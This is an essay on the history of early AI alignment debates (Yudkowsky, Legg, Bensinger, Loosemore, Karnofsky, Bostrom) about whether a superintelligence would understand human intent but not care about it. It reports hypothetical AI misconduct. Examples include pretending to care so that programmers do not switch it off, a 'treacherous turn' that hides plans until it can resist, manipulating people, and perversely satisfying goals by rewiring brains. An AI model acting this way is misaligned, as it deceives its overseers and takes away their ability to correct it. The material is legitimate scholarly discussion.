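Yudkowsky thought Hibbard found the right answer obvious only because he knew what he wanted the AI to do. Someone sorting artworks might say just as confidently that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Some boundaries, he argued, depend on human purposes, and people can't list all those purposes in advance. His most serious example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over her life support. An AI couldn't learn from any collection of pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether switching off her life support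 was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had to decide that.

He then wrote that the novice sees Friendly AI as a matter of forcing an AI to do what you want, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training examples an AI might get in its childhood can convey the boundaries of a word like "good". This sentence is the best support for the view that he expected machines not to understand what people mean. Seven years earlier he had treated making an AI *want* to learn Friendliness as the problem unique to the field, but here he stressed how hard it is to get the idea across.

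There is some basis for quoting this as an Understanding claim, because the AI in the example has learned the wrong concept of a smile. But Yudkowsky limited the claim to what people can teach a young AI by labelling examples, so it is mostly a Specification claim about getting the right concept into the AI's goal before that concept is fixed. It is compatible with the AI working out exactly what Hibbard meant after that point.

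Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky set aside the problem of learning and supposed that Hibbard had taught the AI a concept that covered every expression he would call a smile and nothing else. The AI would behave well while it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". This machine has the right concept of a smile but the wrong goal, like the smile counter described earlier.

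Yudkowsky described Hibbard's AI both as making a mistake about smiles and as having a bad goal from the start, but he gave much more space to the mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay was surprised by this emphasis. The commenter wrote that a superintelligence would be able to tell happy people from unhappy ones, and that the hard problem was deciding what to maximise.

Another commenter thought that even the young AI in the story was too innocent. A few programmers' smiles would be worth almost nothing to it compared with what it could make later by copying faces, so its main reason to behave well would be to trick the programmers, perhaps by telling them that it had grasped the moral purpose behind their training. To do this, it would have to understand its makers quite well before it was very powerful.

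One reader also objected to the argument from counting. If every rule that fits the examples were as good as any other, the reader said, learning from examples would never work, but it often does, and learners can prefer the simpler rule. A commenter called Yvain answered that simplicity wouldn't always pick the right rule. It isn't obvious whether "tank" or "cloudy" is the simpler concept, and an anti-tank unit and a firm that installs solar panels would want different answers from the same photos. I think the objection limits what the counting can prove. Counting shows that a learner needs some bias, but leaves open whether the biases of real learners match ours.

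Six days later Yudkowsky published "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness", in which he guessed why anyone would propose rewarding a superintelligence with smiles. He thought people reason only about the direction of an effect. Being nice to people makes them smile more, so a machine that pursues smiles will be nice. This reasoning ignores the extreme, where being nice is far from the best way to get smiles.

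Readers of that essay disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant. One told another that the issue was whether an AI would care what people wanted, not whether it could find out. A third agreed that this was an issue, but thought Yudkowsky had set it aside in both essays to ask whether people could communicate their wishes at all. This reader said that computers of the time were completely literal, and that Yudkowsky seemed to imagine a superintelligent one would be too. The two readings that people argue about now were both circulating in the summer of 2008 among people who followed him closely.

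### Shane Legg's objection

The best discussion of this is in the comments under *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky argued with Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company DeepMind in 2010.

Legg agreed that rewarding an AI for smiles was a bad idea. But he thought that intelligence was largely the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, and that a superintelligence would have excellent ones. It was "not that stupid," he wrote, and would not confuse happy faces with happy people, though it might still fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal.

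Yudkowsky gave the same reply he had given Hibbard, that being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle how to classify them. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and no deeper fact makes one of these the correct category. He also pointed out that Legg's argument counted against Hibbard. If the AI knows the difference between smiles and happiness and is rewarded for smiles, it will go on pursuing smiles.

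Legg then suggested that a machine with a wide enough experience of the world would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, which people can't define for themselves. He suspected that making the machine adopt these as its goals wouldn't be very hard, because "we can open up its 'brain' and work this out". This is an optimistic Specification claim, and it relies on an optimistic Timing claim, since the machine must have good models of kindness before anyone settles its goal. A much later commenter saw Legg's suggestion as an early form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks.

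Yudkowsky argued that engineers who looked inside the machine would find a slightly different concept from the one they needed. An AI would learn to predict what makes people say yes, which includes cocaine, flawed arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed, and reprogramming their brains. To predict accurately, it has to count all of these as causes of approval. It has no reason to distinguish approval that people would stand by on reflection from approval obtained by these means.

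Legg wasn't persuaded. He said morality is everywhere in human life, in soap operas, in politics and in a phone call from a friend whose relationship has just ended. To predict people, whether to help them or to get rid of them, he argued, any machine would have to understand their values. He compared this to knowing that hemlock is poisonous, which he had learned only from the story of Socrates, without ever seeing any hemlock.

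In his reply, Yudkowsky said he expected an unfriendly superintelligence, to the extent that it was intelligent, to have "highly empirically accurate and well-calibrated" models of human moral reasoning and to use them to manipulate people. This is a very clear optimistic Understanding claim about a finished superintelligence, and it shows that he held the view in 2008, whatever readers took from the essay above it. Fewer people read the comments than the essay, so the reply is better evidence of what he thought than of what he had told the public.

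He added a qualification that the phrase "knows but does not care" leaves out. He thought the AI would know everything about what people *believe* to be right but would never think about what *is* right, by which he meant the conclusions people would reach if they knew the facts and reflected for long enough. He compared this to predicting a man called Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. You need to know what Bob believes about the safe, but as long as he can't open it, you don't need to know whether the diamond is there. Similarly, the AI has no use for working out what is right, so in that respect it does fall short of understanding what people want.

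In the same comment, Yudkowsky made a concession that bears on Legg's proposal. He said that an AI meant to extrapolate human wishes could learn most of what it needed by looking at people. He called the remaining step, from how people actually reason to an idealised version of it, "relatively short", and said programmers might manage it themselves with a modest amount of further learning by the machine, though he warned that a realistic account might be more complicated. This is much more hopeful than the essay's remarks about communication, but the two are compatible because the essay is about labelled examples and the comment is about studying people in general. Someone who had read only the essay would still have got a gloomier idea of the Specification problem than Yudkowsky seems to have held at the time.

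### The Golem Genie

Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" combined several of these arguments. It said that a short phrase such as "a positive outcome" hides a great deal of complexity. People fail to notice this partly because they consider only plans they would find acceptable when they think about how to reach a goal. They also imagine a human-like ghost in the machine that interprets the code for them. This is again mainly a Specification claim, and it uses the ghost argument from 2008 to explain why programmers can't count on the machine to fill in what they leave out.

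Of these essays, Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) has the passage that comes closest to saying that a superintelligence won't understand us. It asks readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie who will return in fifty years, when they must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. If they have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone explains to it. The paper calls it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows instructions exactly. In one version, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

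In "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm described a genie with enormous power and a second property they called "Literalness". The genie "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and acts in ways that violate what people think of as common sense. They said that a superintelligent machine would resemble it. The machine's pursuit of its goals would not be "mediated by what we call 'common sense'", a set of psychological adaptations that humans have and that an artificial mind might lack.

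Readers had good reasons to take this as an Understanding claim. A mind recognises things when it takes in information, so a genie that recognises only precise specifications presumably can't make sense of a vague one. Most people would also count common sense as part of understanding. Muehlhauser and Helm applied the idea directly to AI, which Yudkowsky hadn't done with the Outcome Pump. In describing the genie, they never say that the machine would have an accurate picture of human morality, as Yudkowsky had said to Legg. A reader could naturally conclude from the passage that MIRI expected superintelligent machines to take instructions literally.

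Still, the sentence about the machine is narrower than the one about the genie, since it says only that common sense won't guide how the machine pursues its goals. The rest of the paper depends on the machine knowing a lot about people. If programmers tell it to satisfy human desires, it might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. Human desires conflict, and some people can get what they want only if others don't, so changing the desires could be easier than satisfying them. A machine that did this would need to understand human desire in great detail. If programmers add rules outside its goals, it would treat them as obstacles and get round the *intentions* behind them more effectively than a lawyer looking for loopholes, which is hard to do reliably without some idea of what those intentions are.

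The paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. It adds that the machine need not have "understanding" in the sense of John Searle, the philosopher who argued that a program could handle language perfectly without understanding any of it. The definition leaves open whether the machine knows what people mean, and the paper mostly doesn't address that question.

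The essays focused much more on how badly people understand themselves than on how machines might misunderstand them. They described an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photos before asking the men to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the woman they had just rejected. One said that he liked her smile, although he had picked a woman with a solemn face. If people don't know what they want, they can't write it down for a machine. The essays also quoted Minsky's 1984 warning about misinterpreted goals as an early discussion of the difficulty of specifying human values.

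Muehlhauser and Helm also told the tank story, quoting a version by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart in which the tanks were photographed in sunny rather than cloudy weather. The quoted passage concludes that a network will generalise as we would only if it has our common-sense picture of the world. This is an Understanding claim, and a reasonable one for a network that is learning its goal from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a safe goal must be explicit. People would then have to specify that goal, which Muehlhauser and Helm themselves said people can't do.

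They proposed that researchers study how the brain represents value, perhaps extract a consistent set of preferences from the part of it that plans ahead, and then extrapolate those preferences, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. This wouldn't require anyone to write out human values by hand. They don't seem to have considered asking the machine to do this research while it was still safe to ask.

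A later paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, attacks the picture of intelligence behind all this. It argues that most people would think someone insane for proposing to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, yet Muehlhauser implied that the same proposal from a machine would be consistent with superintelligence. It is consistent by the definition in Muehlhauser's paper, because rewiring brains may be a very efficient way to reach the goal that the programmers set. The critic uses "intelligent" as most people do, to include some sense of which plans are reasonable. Anyone who reads the Golem Genie passage with that meaning in mind will take it as a prediction that the machine will be stupid.

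## What does "The genie knows, but doesn't care" argue?

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, argued that such scenarios were absurd in an article for the IEET called "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence". He argued that a machine that couldn't tell pleasure from a dopamine drip would be equally confused about almost everything else. It might not know that a million amps would fry its own circuits, or which end of a ray gun to point at an enemy. Because it would have been this confused throughout its development, it would never have become powerful.

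Hibbard's complaint about smiley faces in 2006 was that a very intelligent machine wouldn't make such a mistake. Loosemore's version is stronger because it adds that a machine prone to such mistakes would never become very intelligent. That is a good argument against anyone who expects disaster from a machine that misunderstands people.

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who later worked for MIRI, replied on the site in September 2013 with the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". It opens with a parable in which someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for it to fulfil their values, and ends up wailing in a heap of ashes. The summoner reasons that this can't have happened, because a superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody designed this one to hate people. Bensinger answered that the superintelligence may have understood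 the wish perfectly well and not cared what the summoner meant by it.

### What the genie doesn't care about

Bensinger's machine follows its utility function exactly, so "doesn't care" means that it is indifferent to what its programmers had in mind when they wrote that function, not that it disobeys them. He expected a superintelligence to simulate its programmers accurately enough to know that they would regret their code. It would still carry on turning the energy of the Virgo Supercluster into paperclips, because its utility function gives their regret no weight.

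Bensinger wrote that a real wish machine, if it listened to us at all, would respond in whatever way best fitted its own values. The genie is a slightly confusing comparison, because genies in stories take orders. Bensinger's genie already has a goal when it hears a wish, and it treats the wish as just more information about the person who made it.

Bensinger quoted someone making the obvious objection that if the AI doesn't know you want paperclips without any deaths, it can't be a superintelligence, and if it does know, you can program it to make paperclips in the way that you mean. This is a better objection than the summoner's because it accepts that knowing and caring are different and proposes to connect them. Most of the essay is about why connecting them is hard.

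### Teaching a machine to do what we mean

Bensinger compared three ways to build a machine that does what people want. Programmers could work out human preferences themselves and write them into the code. They could write a general procedure for discovering preferences and let the machine apply it to us, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Or they could solve the problem of meaning in general, so that the machine follows the real meaning of any instruction, and then tell it in English to satisfy human preferences.

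Bensinger had seven objections to teaching the machine meaning, an approach that sounds easiest because it leaves so much to the machine. Several are about how hard meaning is. Meaning might be ten thousand separate problems, if brains store different kinds of content in different ways. It might also include the problem of preference, because turning any human concept into a rule that works in every situation may require knowing a good deal about how human values work. In that case, programming an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" would be at least as hard as programming it to be Friendly.

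Even if the two problems are separate, language might be the messier one, since it evolved recently and is closely tied to culture. If it is the easier one, it could still be extraordinarily difficult. Bensinger pointed out that human concepts lack neat definitions, change over time, and aren't obvious even to the people who use them.

These four objections assume that people have to solve the problem of meaning before a machine can use the solution. A machine that learned language from examples might avoid them, a possibility the essay doesn't discuss. The objections are also repeatedly hedged with "may". Bensinger concluded that an AI's linguistic competence wasn't unambiguously the right target and wasn't "easy or solved", which is a weaker claim than saying that machines would be bad at language.

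"The genie knows, but doesn't care" also objects that somebody has to get the machine started. Programmers can't simply tell a seed AI to start understanding what they mean, because it may not be sophisticated enough to understand that instruction. The seventh point, described as the one that caused the most confusion, is that programmers can't ask a superintelligence what code they should have used to build it.

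The remaining objection holds even if the seed understands what our commands mean. Bensinger wrote that the word "do" in "do what you're told" still leaves "a lot of dangerous wiggle room". Part of fulfilling a request responsibly depends on goals and intentions that the speaker never mentions, and an AI that doesn't already understand and care about human values "may misunderstand (or misvalue)" that part. This wording includes both an Understanding claim and a Caring claim without choosing between them.

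One reader objected that formal specifications were riskier than plain English, because a single mistake can make a formal system collapse, just as one false belief lets a theorem prover prove any falsehood. The reader thought plain English might go wrong too, but that the worst case would be more like "With Folded Hands", Jack Williamson's story in which robots look after people so zealously that people have nothing left to do. Bensinger answered that the AI "thinks in math" either way. If you speak to it instead of coding your meaning in, the AI has to reconstruct a formal representation of that meaning itself, which adds a stage at which something can go wrong.

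Another reader suspected that an AI told what to do in English would have a reason to misunderstand. It would in effect be maximising whatever it thinks the sentence means, so it could make its goal easier to achieve by changing its mind about the meaning. Someone replied that the AI would judge any such change by its present interpretation and reject it, which is essentially Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity. The reply seems right, but it raises a problem for giving an AI its goals in English. A seed AI with a poor grasp of English may protect a poor interpretation, so the quality of its early understanding could have a lasting effect.

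Years later, a commenter under the essay argued that Constitutional AI shows a program can use its understanding of ethics to alter its own motives. In this method, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, then trains on the results. The example is evidence against the idea that programmers must first produce a theory of meaning. It is less decisive about the ambiguity of "do", because better answers don't show what the system would pursue in situations unlike its training.

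### The seed and what it becomes

Bensinger thought the critical mistake was confusing the seed AI that people program with the superintelligence it turns itself into. He agreed that the genie should understand a wish "better than you do". But he argued that superintelligence implies only that the machine's model of the world can include your values, not that its utility function points to them. The programmers write that function without fully understanding human values, and their imperfect understanding keeps shaping the machine's behaviour long after the machine itself understands everything.

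Bensinger argued that if programmers wanted a seed AI to discard its old values and become Friendly once it was intelligent enough to know what that means, they would have to code that instruction too. The machine has no built-in understanding of what they mean by "Friendly", so they would have to supply criteria for recognising it. If one of the criteria is slightly off, the AI will still follow it and turn itself into the wrong thing.

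"The genie knows, but doesn't care" concedes that an unfriendly superintelligence could solve the theory of Friendliness, and could rewrite itself to be Friendly if it wished. But no argument or discovery would give it that wish unless something in its decision criteria already favoured it. If programmers found the lines of code that make an AI care about their true intentions, they would have solved Friendliness theory, not avoided it.

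"The genie knows, but doesn't care" is very optimistic about how well a superintelligence would understand people, but doubtful about the seed AI. The title covers only the first point. The essay supports the claim that these writers expected a superintelligence to understand us, but it doesn't show that they expected this of all machines, since Bensinger also said that the early machine might not understand an instruction. His doubts about pinpointing Friendliness in advance are the part that bears on Barnett's later complaint.

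Bensinger doubts that the seed AI would understand people, but he does not rule it out. He wrote that a self-improving AI "need not" be able both to rewrite software and to extrapolate human preferences perfectly. To set off an intelligence explosion, it only has to be good at programming good programmers. The essay's opening summary is also conditional, calling the problem urgent if we are likely to make a decent artificial programmer before an excellent artificial ethicist.

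Bensinger gave several reasons to expect people to solve intelligence before Friendliness. Far more people were working on AI than on Friendliness. Intelligence helps with nearly every goal and Friendliness with hardly any, so short-sighted people have more reason to build intelligence. Intelligence is also easier to improve by degrees. A feedback loop can reward a machine for getting smarter, but it's hard to set one up that rewards increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. Bensinger thought that a half-good being editing its own morality was at least as likely to move toward 40% goodness as toward 60%.

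All these reasons concern ethics, and he set a very high standard. He remarked that most humans, given unlimited power, would be unintentionally Unfriendly. By that standard, a seed AI that understood requests as well as an ordinary person would still fail. The essay therefore says little about when a machine could follow an everyday instruction, which is a much easier task.

Even if an AI understood human intent early, that might not be reassuring. One commenter described an AI whose programmers press a reward button when it behaves morally. Like the smile-seeking AI in the 2008 comments, it would have a reason to tell them that their method had worked while they could still correct it.

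### Could we ask a machine that doesn't act?

For his objection about the word "do", Bensinger referred readers to the second part of an argument Yudkowsky made in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) had explained why GiveWell, which he helped run and which recommends charities to donors, would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute.

One of Karnofsky's complaints was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route itself. Karnofsky wrote that a tool might sometimes "misinterpret" a question and put the wrong answer at the top, but that it had no driving goal and so no reason to trick anybody. He thus separated failures of understanding from failures of motive more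 than a year before Bensinger's essay, and he was much less worried about failures of understanding.

Karnofsky also thought that a very capable tool could help people think through the problem of Friendliness, perhaps so well that all the earlier theory would become pointless. This directly challenges Bensinger's seventh objection, because although nobody can consult a superintelligence before building its seed, people might consult a capable machine that only answers questions. He expected machines to become able to improve themselves dramatically when they reached strong general intelligence or later. If so, any program able to serve as a dangerous seed could probably have served as a very good adviser first. But on Bensinger's view, a good programmer need not be a good moral psychologist, so the adviser would be less useful where people would need it.

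Karnofsky was pessimistic for a different reason. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument for the safety of its goal, and that 100 of the world's most able and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute then switched on an all-powerful agent. One danger he listed was that the utility function could be perfectly safe but the machine's model of the world could have a flaw that emerges only after the machine has substantially changed its surroundings. This is a rare example of a writer worrying that a powerful machine with the right goal could have false beliefs.

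Yudkowsky's reply concentrated on what the tool would have to contain. Karnofsky had sketched it in a few lines of code, beginning with a function that turns the user's input into a utility function, which he described as a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants. Yudkowsky called this step "magical", along with the model of the world, the search for a plan, and the explanation to the user, meaning only that nobody had said how they worked. He objected that Karnofsky's design took the ability to understand a request for granted, but he didn't claim that a machine could never have it.

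Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying an answer was a harmless last step. Deep Blue, the chess computer, can recommend moving a pawn, but its reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. A planning machine might recommend a DNA sequence that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. Somebody has to decide what the machine shows and how. If the programmers ask for explanations that make the user's beliefs more accurate, the machine will choose explanations for their effect on the user.

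"The genie knows, but doesn't care" borrows an example from a commenter. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he can't get rid of it, that he will die soon, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the report true. The machine understands the patient well enough to predict his despair, but it has no reason to count his death as a failure.

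Karnofsky could fairly answer that his tool doesn't select explanations for their effects. It runs its calculation and then prints a summary, and he had explicitly said that neither step was an instruction to maximise anything. The patient example doesn't apply to such a tool. But as the answers become more complicated, it gets harder to write a useful summary without some standard for what a good one is, and Yudkowsky's point applies to that standard.

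According to Yudkowsky, people who proposed AI designs often responded to such examples by saying that of course they hadn't meant that. His remark is close to Bensinger's distinction, because the machine runs the mathematics, which doesn't include what the designers meant. Yudkowsky wrote that "Just make suggestions" was only "more English".

The distinction between knowing what humans want and caring about it is older than "The genie knows, but doesn't care." It appears in a 2001 comic dialogue in which the AI says "So what?", and in Yudkowsky's 2008 comment to Legg. Bensinger stated it at length, gave it a memorable title, and separated what the superintelligence knows from what the seed AI knows, which earlier texts had often left readers to work out.

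Readers of his essay also returned to the idea of asking a machine that can't act. One suggested locking the AI in a box and getting it to design a Friendly one. Another replied that an AI you could trust with this request would already be Friendly. The first answered that you could check the design instead of trusting it. A commenter objected that the box would be unsafe because an AI able to design a Friendly AI must understand people well enough to predict which designs or insights would lead them to do what it wanted.

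### Loosemore says he meant something else

Loosemore replied in the discussion under the essay that Bensinger had answered the wrong argument. He said he was attacking the idea of a machine that is hopelessly incoherent about happiness but brilliantly coherent about everything else, including how to stop people from switching it off. He asked why it should pass all the other tests while "flunking the first test like a village idiot". He denied having claimed that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to be dangerous.

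If Bensinger misread Loosemore, the mistake is understandable, because the passage he quoted begins with a machine that "could not understand the difference" between maximising pleasure and the drip. In his clarified version, Loosemore imagined an AI that describes its goal in words to its programmers, who agree with the description. Its goal code then recommends an action that violates every part of that description. He said any sensible goal code would compare its recommendations with the description and shut down for repair when the two conflicted.

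Another reader replied that the programmers thought they had given the AI goal X but had actually given it Z, and that everything it does is consistent with Z. Loosemore rejected this because he was discussing a scenario that other people had proposed. By his account, Muehlhauser had told a radio audience that a superintelligence might sincerely think it was making us happy when it put us on the drip.

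Something Muehlhauser had published gives Loosemore some support. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* warned that "a machine successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" could still go badly wrong, for example by rewiring people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. A machine that really had benevolent motives would care about what people wanted, so "knows but doesn't care" doesn't describe it. The sentence after that warning gives the machine's goal as maximising human happiness, which is much cruder than benevolence, and the confusion probably came from loose wording. Still, read literally, the FAQ describes a benevolent machine making an appalling mistake, which is the idea Loosemore was attacking.

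### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore gave a fuller version of his case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip: Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2014), which objected to Muehlhauser's use of the word "superintelligence".

The paper traces the scenarios to an assumption about how people will build AI. In what Loosemore called a *Canonical Logical AI*, each symbol stands for something definite in the world, and the system combines symbols into statements to which it assigns degrees of truth. Its goals take the same form, and a utility function ranks outcomes. His alternative was *Swarm Relaxation Intelligence*, in which many simple elements keep adjusting to each other until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. A weak constraint is one that the others can override. No single element has a clear meaning, no single statement contains the goal,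 and the system uses the same process for its motives as for its thinking.

He counted no examples of the logical kind that function at or near the human level, and about seven billion of the other kind, all of them people.

According to Loosemore, the logical AI of the scenarios has a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" built into it. Even when its own engineers tell it that a conclusion is crazy, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. Yet a very intelligent machine would know that its more abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short at a point that can change the answer. It would therefore know that it was fallible while acting as if it weren't. Loosemore thought that such a machine would either break down or redesign itself as a swarm, with the code for checking its plans against its designers'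 intentions in as secure a place as possible, so that even the worst design would end up safe.

Loosemore offered two pieces of evidence that someone at MIRI believed in this doctrine. One was an imaginary conversation in which the programmers tell the machine that its dopamine plan must come from a design error. In the 2014 paper, he wrote that the scenarios make sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care." That machine could be Bensinger's, which may admit to any number of errors and carry on. In the longer version that Loosemore posted on LessWrong in 2015, the machine says that it doesn't care because its conclusions are correct by the doctrine, which means it believes that it is infallible.

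Loosemore's other evidence was the Golem Genie, which recognises only precise specifications. He called this a clear statement of the doctrine. But the passage is about what kind of rule the genie responds to, and it doesn't describe the genie as having any belief in its own reasoning. Muehlhauser and Helm state the problem in Bensinger's order in their abstract, since the solution they consider is to make the AI want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control.

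The paper's argument is stronger against a passage in Yudkowsky's 2011 paper about an instruction called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"). Yudkowsky said that code that checks the AI's preferences might be an extremely good idea, but warned that the AI could satisfy such code by rewiring its programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first.

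Loosemore and Yudkowsky were talking about different programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correcting the code would raise the programmers' satisfaction to 90 out of 100, and that rewiring their brains would raise it to 100. An AI that maximises their satisfaction will rewire them without breaking any rule. An AI that needs permission for every action can't rewire them without it. Loosemore accused Yudkowsky of secretly putting efficiency above every other directive, but Yudkowsky's example doesn't need that, since rewiring scores highest on satisfaction alone. Loosemore could still fairly say that the programmers could choose the permission rule, but they would then have to define permission and specify what the AI may do to get it.

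### Did the replies in 2015 meet him?

When Loosemore posted the argument on LessWrong, many readers began by disputing the doctrine. The reply quoted earlier, which said the AI would understand its programmers perfectly well but wouldn't care, came from this discussion. Loosemore answered that he had invented the phrase only to label what MIRI's writers said their AI would do. He also reported that Steve Omohundro had readily agreed in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the systems Omohundro wrote about. Omohundro's 2008 paper had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and resist being turned off.

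One commenter suggested the term "goal infallibility" for an AI that can be corrected about its beliefs but not argued out of its goal. A nanny AI whose goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a set of recorded examples may be humble about all its beliefs and grateful for advice about chemistry, but talk of true happiness or human rights won't persuade it that it has misread its goal. If its goal were instead to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, you could convince it that it had misunderstood their words, and it would change its behaviour. But you couldn't convince it to listen to the rest of humanity as well.

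Another commenter noticed that Loosemore had described the doctrine in two ways. An AI might do something dumb because it thinks its reasoning is correct, or it might realise that the action is dumb and be unable to stop itself. Loosemore said he had meant something very close to the second. That rather weakens the contradiction at the centre of his paper, which is that the AI would believe itself both fallible and infallible. The replies succeed on this point, because an AI that knows its programmers wanted something else and pursues its own goal anyway doesn't hold inconsistent beliefs.

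"The genie knows, but doesn't care" is less effective against Loosemore's claim about development. Loosemore admitted that some planning mechanisms "absolutely" would produce the crazy behaviour in the scenarios. But he thought these mechanisms would behave just as incoherently everywhere else, so an AI that relied on them would never learn enough to outwit anybody.

A reader compared the problem to an AI with a bug in its arithmetic. The AI never finds the mistake because it checks its sums with the same faulty code. This explains how an error can survive in an intelligent system, but Loosemore could reply that a machine unable to add won't take over the world. A bad goal is different because it needn't make the machine's predictions any less accurate. The machine that counts smiles can excel at physics, engineering and psychology, because all three help it get more smiles.

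Someone with experience of numerical optimisation described how George Dantzig, a pioneer of the field, tried to have a computer design his diet. One of its solutions called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had perfectly solved the problem as Dantzig had written it. The story shows that a program can competently pursue a silly goal, although a diet program is far from a superintelligence and Dantzig could reject the answer before it did any harm.

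The same discussion produced a better example. People have worked out roughly what evolution selected them for, but they don't care and happily subvert it to get what they want, for instance by using contraception. People are also Loosemore's seven billion swarm intelligences, so his preferred design doesn't rule out the pattern that Bensinger described. Another reader noted that some members of this supposedly stable population will kill people who get in their way.

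Loosemore's strongest remaining argument was about architecture. Bensinger's machine stores its goal separately from its growing knowledge, so learning more never changes the goal. Several participants agreed with Loosemore that this separation is a design choice and not a law. One said that Bensinger's essay showed how a fairly specific architecture would behave, but "fails in it's intended goal" of showing that such behaviour was universal or likely. The criticism is fair, because the essay explains why knowledge alone doesn't produce caring but gives less reason to think that builders will keep the two apart. Another commenter said that the risk would be much harder to see if the same software both interpreted human values and carried out plans.

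Loosemore said his kind of AI would check whether its plans give people choices or force something on them, and would consult a sample of people before doing anything forceful. A critic asked how programmers would find the concept of force inside the machine, which might contain several similar concepts that agree on every test but differ in some important case. Psychological manipulation, for example, can look like giving people a choice. Loosemore replied that in a swarm the concept of manipulation would already be connected to deception, harm and unfriendliness, so the system would misjudge it only if thousands of separate constraints failed at once.

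He compared this to looking at a scene, where many small clues combine into one interpretation. His opponent said that people mostly agree about what is in a picture, but that a large minority will dissent on almost any moral question, and that an AI weighing all their views could still reach a conclusion some of them find monstrous.

Nobody could test any of this because, as Loosemore acknowledged, no one had built a full swarm intelligence. He told the thread that he was keeping much of the design secret because the mechanisms that made the AI's motives safe would also make it extremely powerful.

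## What did Bostrom's Superintelligence say?

In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made at book length much the same case that Loosemore's opponents had made in blog posts, conference papers and an FAQ. People on LessWrong were still disagreeing about one sentence in its eighth chapter in November 2025, partly because Bostrom wrote about understanding in four different chapters and didn't always have the same machine in mind.

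### From smiles to electrodes

In chapter 8, Bostrom listed ways in which a technically successful AI project could end in catastrophe. One is *perverse instantiation*, in which a superintelligence meets the criteria of its goal in a way that goes against what the programmers intended. The smile-counting machine described earlier is one of his examples. Bostrom imagined the programmers trying to repair its goal. They forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They then tell it to make people happy instead, so it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

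Bostrom thought the electrodes were rather inefficient. He wrote that a superintelligence could instead copy people's minds into computers, give the copies a digital drug, record one minute of the resulting ecstasy and play it on a loop forever. This would work only if the copies counted as "us".

Bostrom's electrode example assumes that the programmers have somehow managed to represent the concept of happiness inside the seed AI, which they must do before it can have a goal about happiness. He called this a difficult problem and put it off until chapter 12. He therefore feared the electrode outcome even if the programmers solved that problem. The AI in his example does pursue happiness, or at least pleasure, but the programmers turn out to have wanted other things as well.

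He then imagined a reader objecting that a superintelligent machine must surely know that nobody meant this. He replied that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code.

The machine would still take some interest in what its programmers meant, as a means to an end. It might find out so that it could pretend to care, which would make them less likely to switch it off or change its goal while they still could. Here Bostrom combined an optimistic Understanding claim with a pessimistic Caring claim, as Bensinger had done in his essay the year before. MIRI's later papers on value learning cite this chapter.

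A story a few pages earlier better shows how Bostrom imagined the machine developing. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by pleasing the sponsor in something like the intended way, so it answers questions helpfully, shows a delightful personality and makes money. It gets better at this until it is intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it isn't yet strong enough to resist the people around it, it may hide the idea and wait. Bostrom called this sort of change a *treacherous turn*. The young AI presumably understands people fairly well, since it charms its sponsor for quite a long time.

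Readers at the time understood Bostrom's reply to the protest that this is not what we meant. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group that reached the chapter in December 2014, gives the reply as "Yes, it knows". That is firmer than Bostrom, who wrote that the AI "may" understand this.

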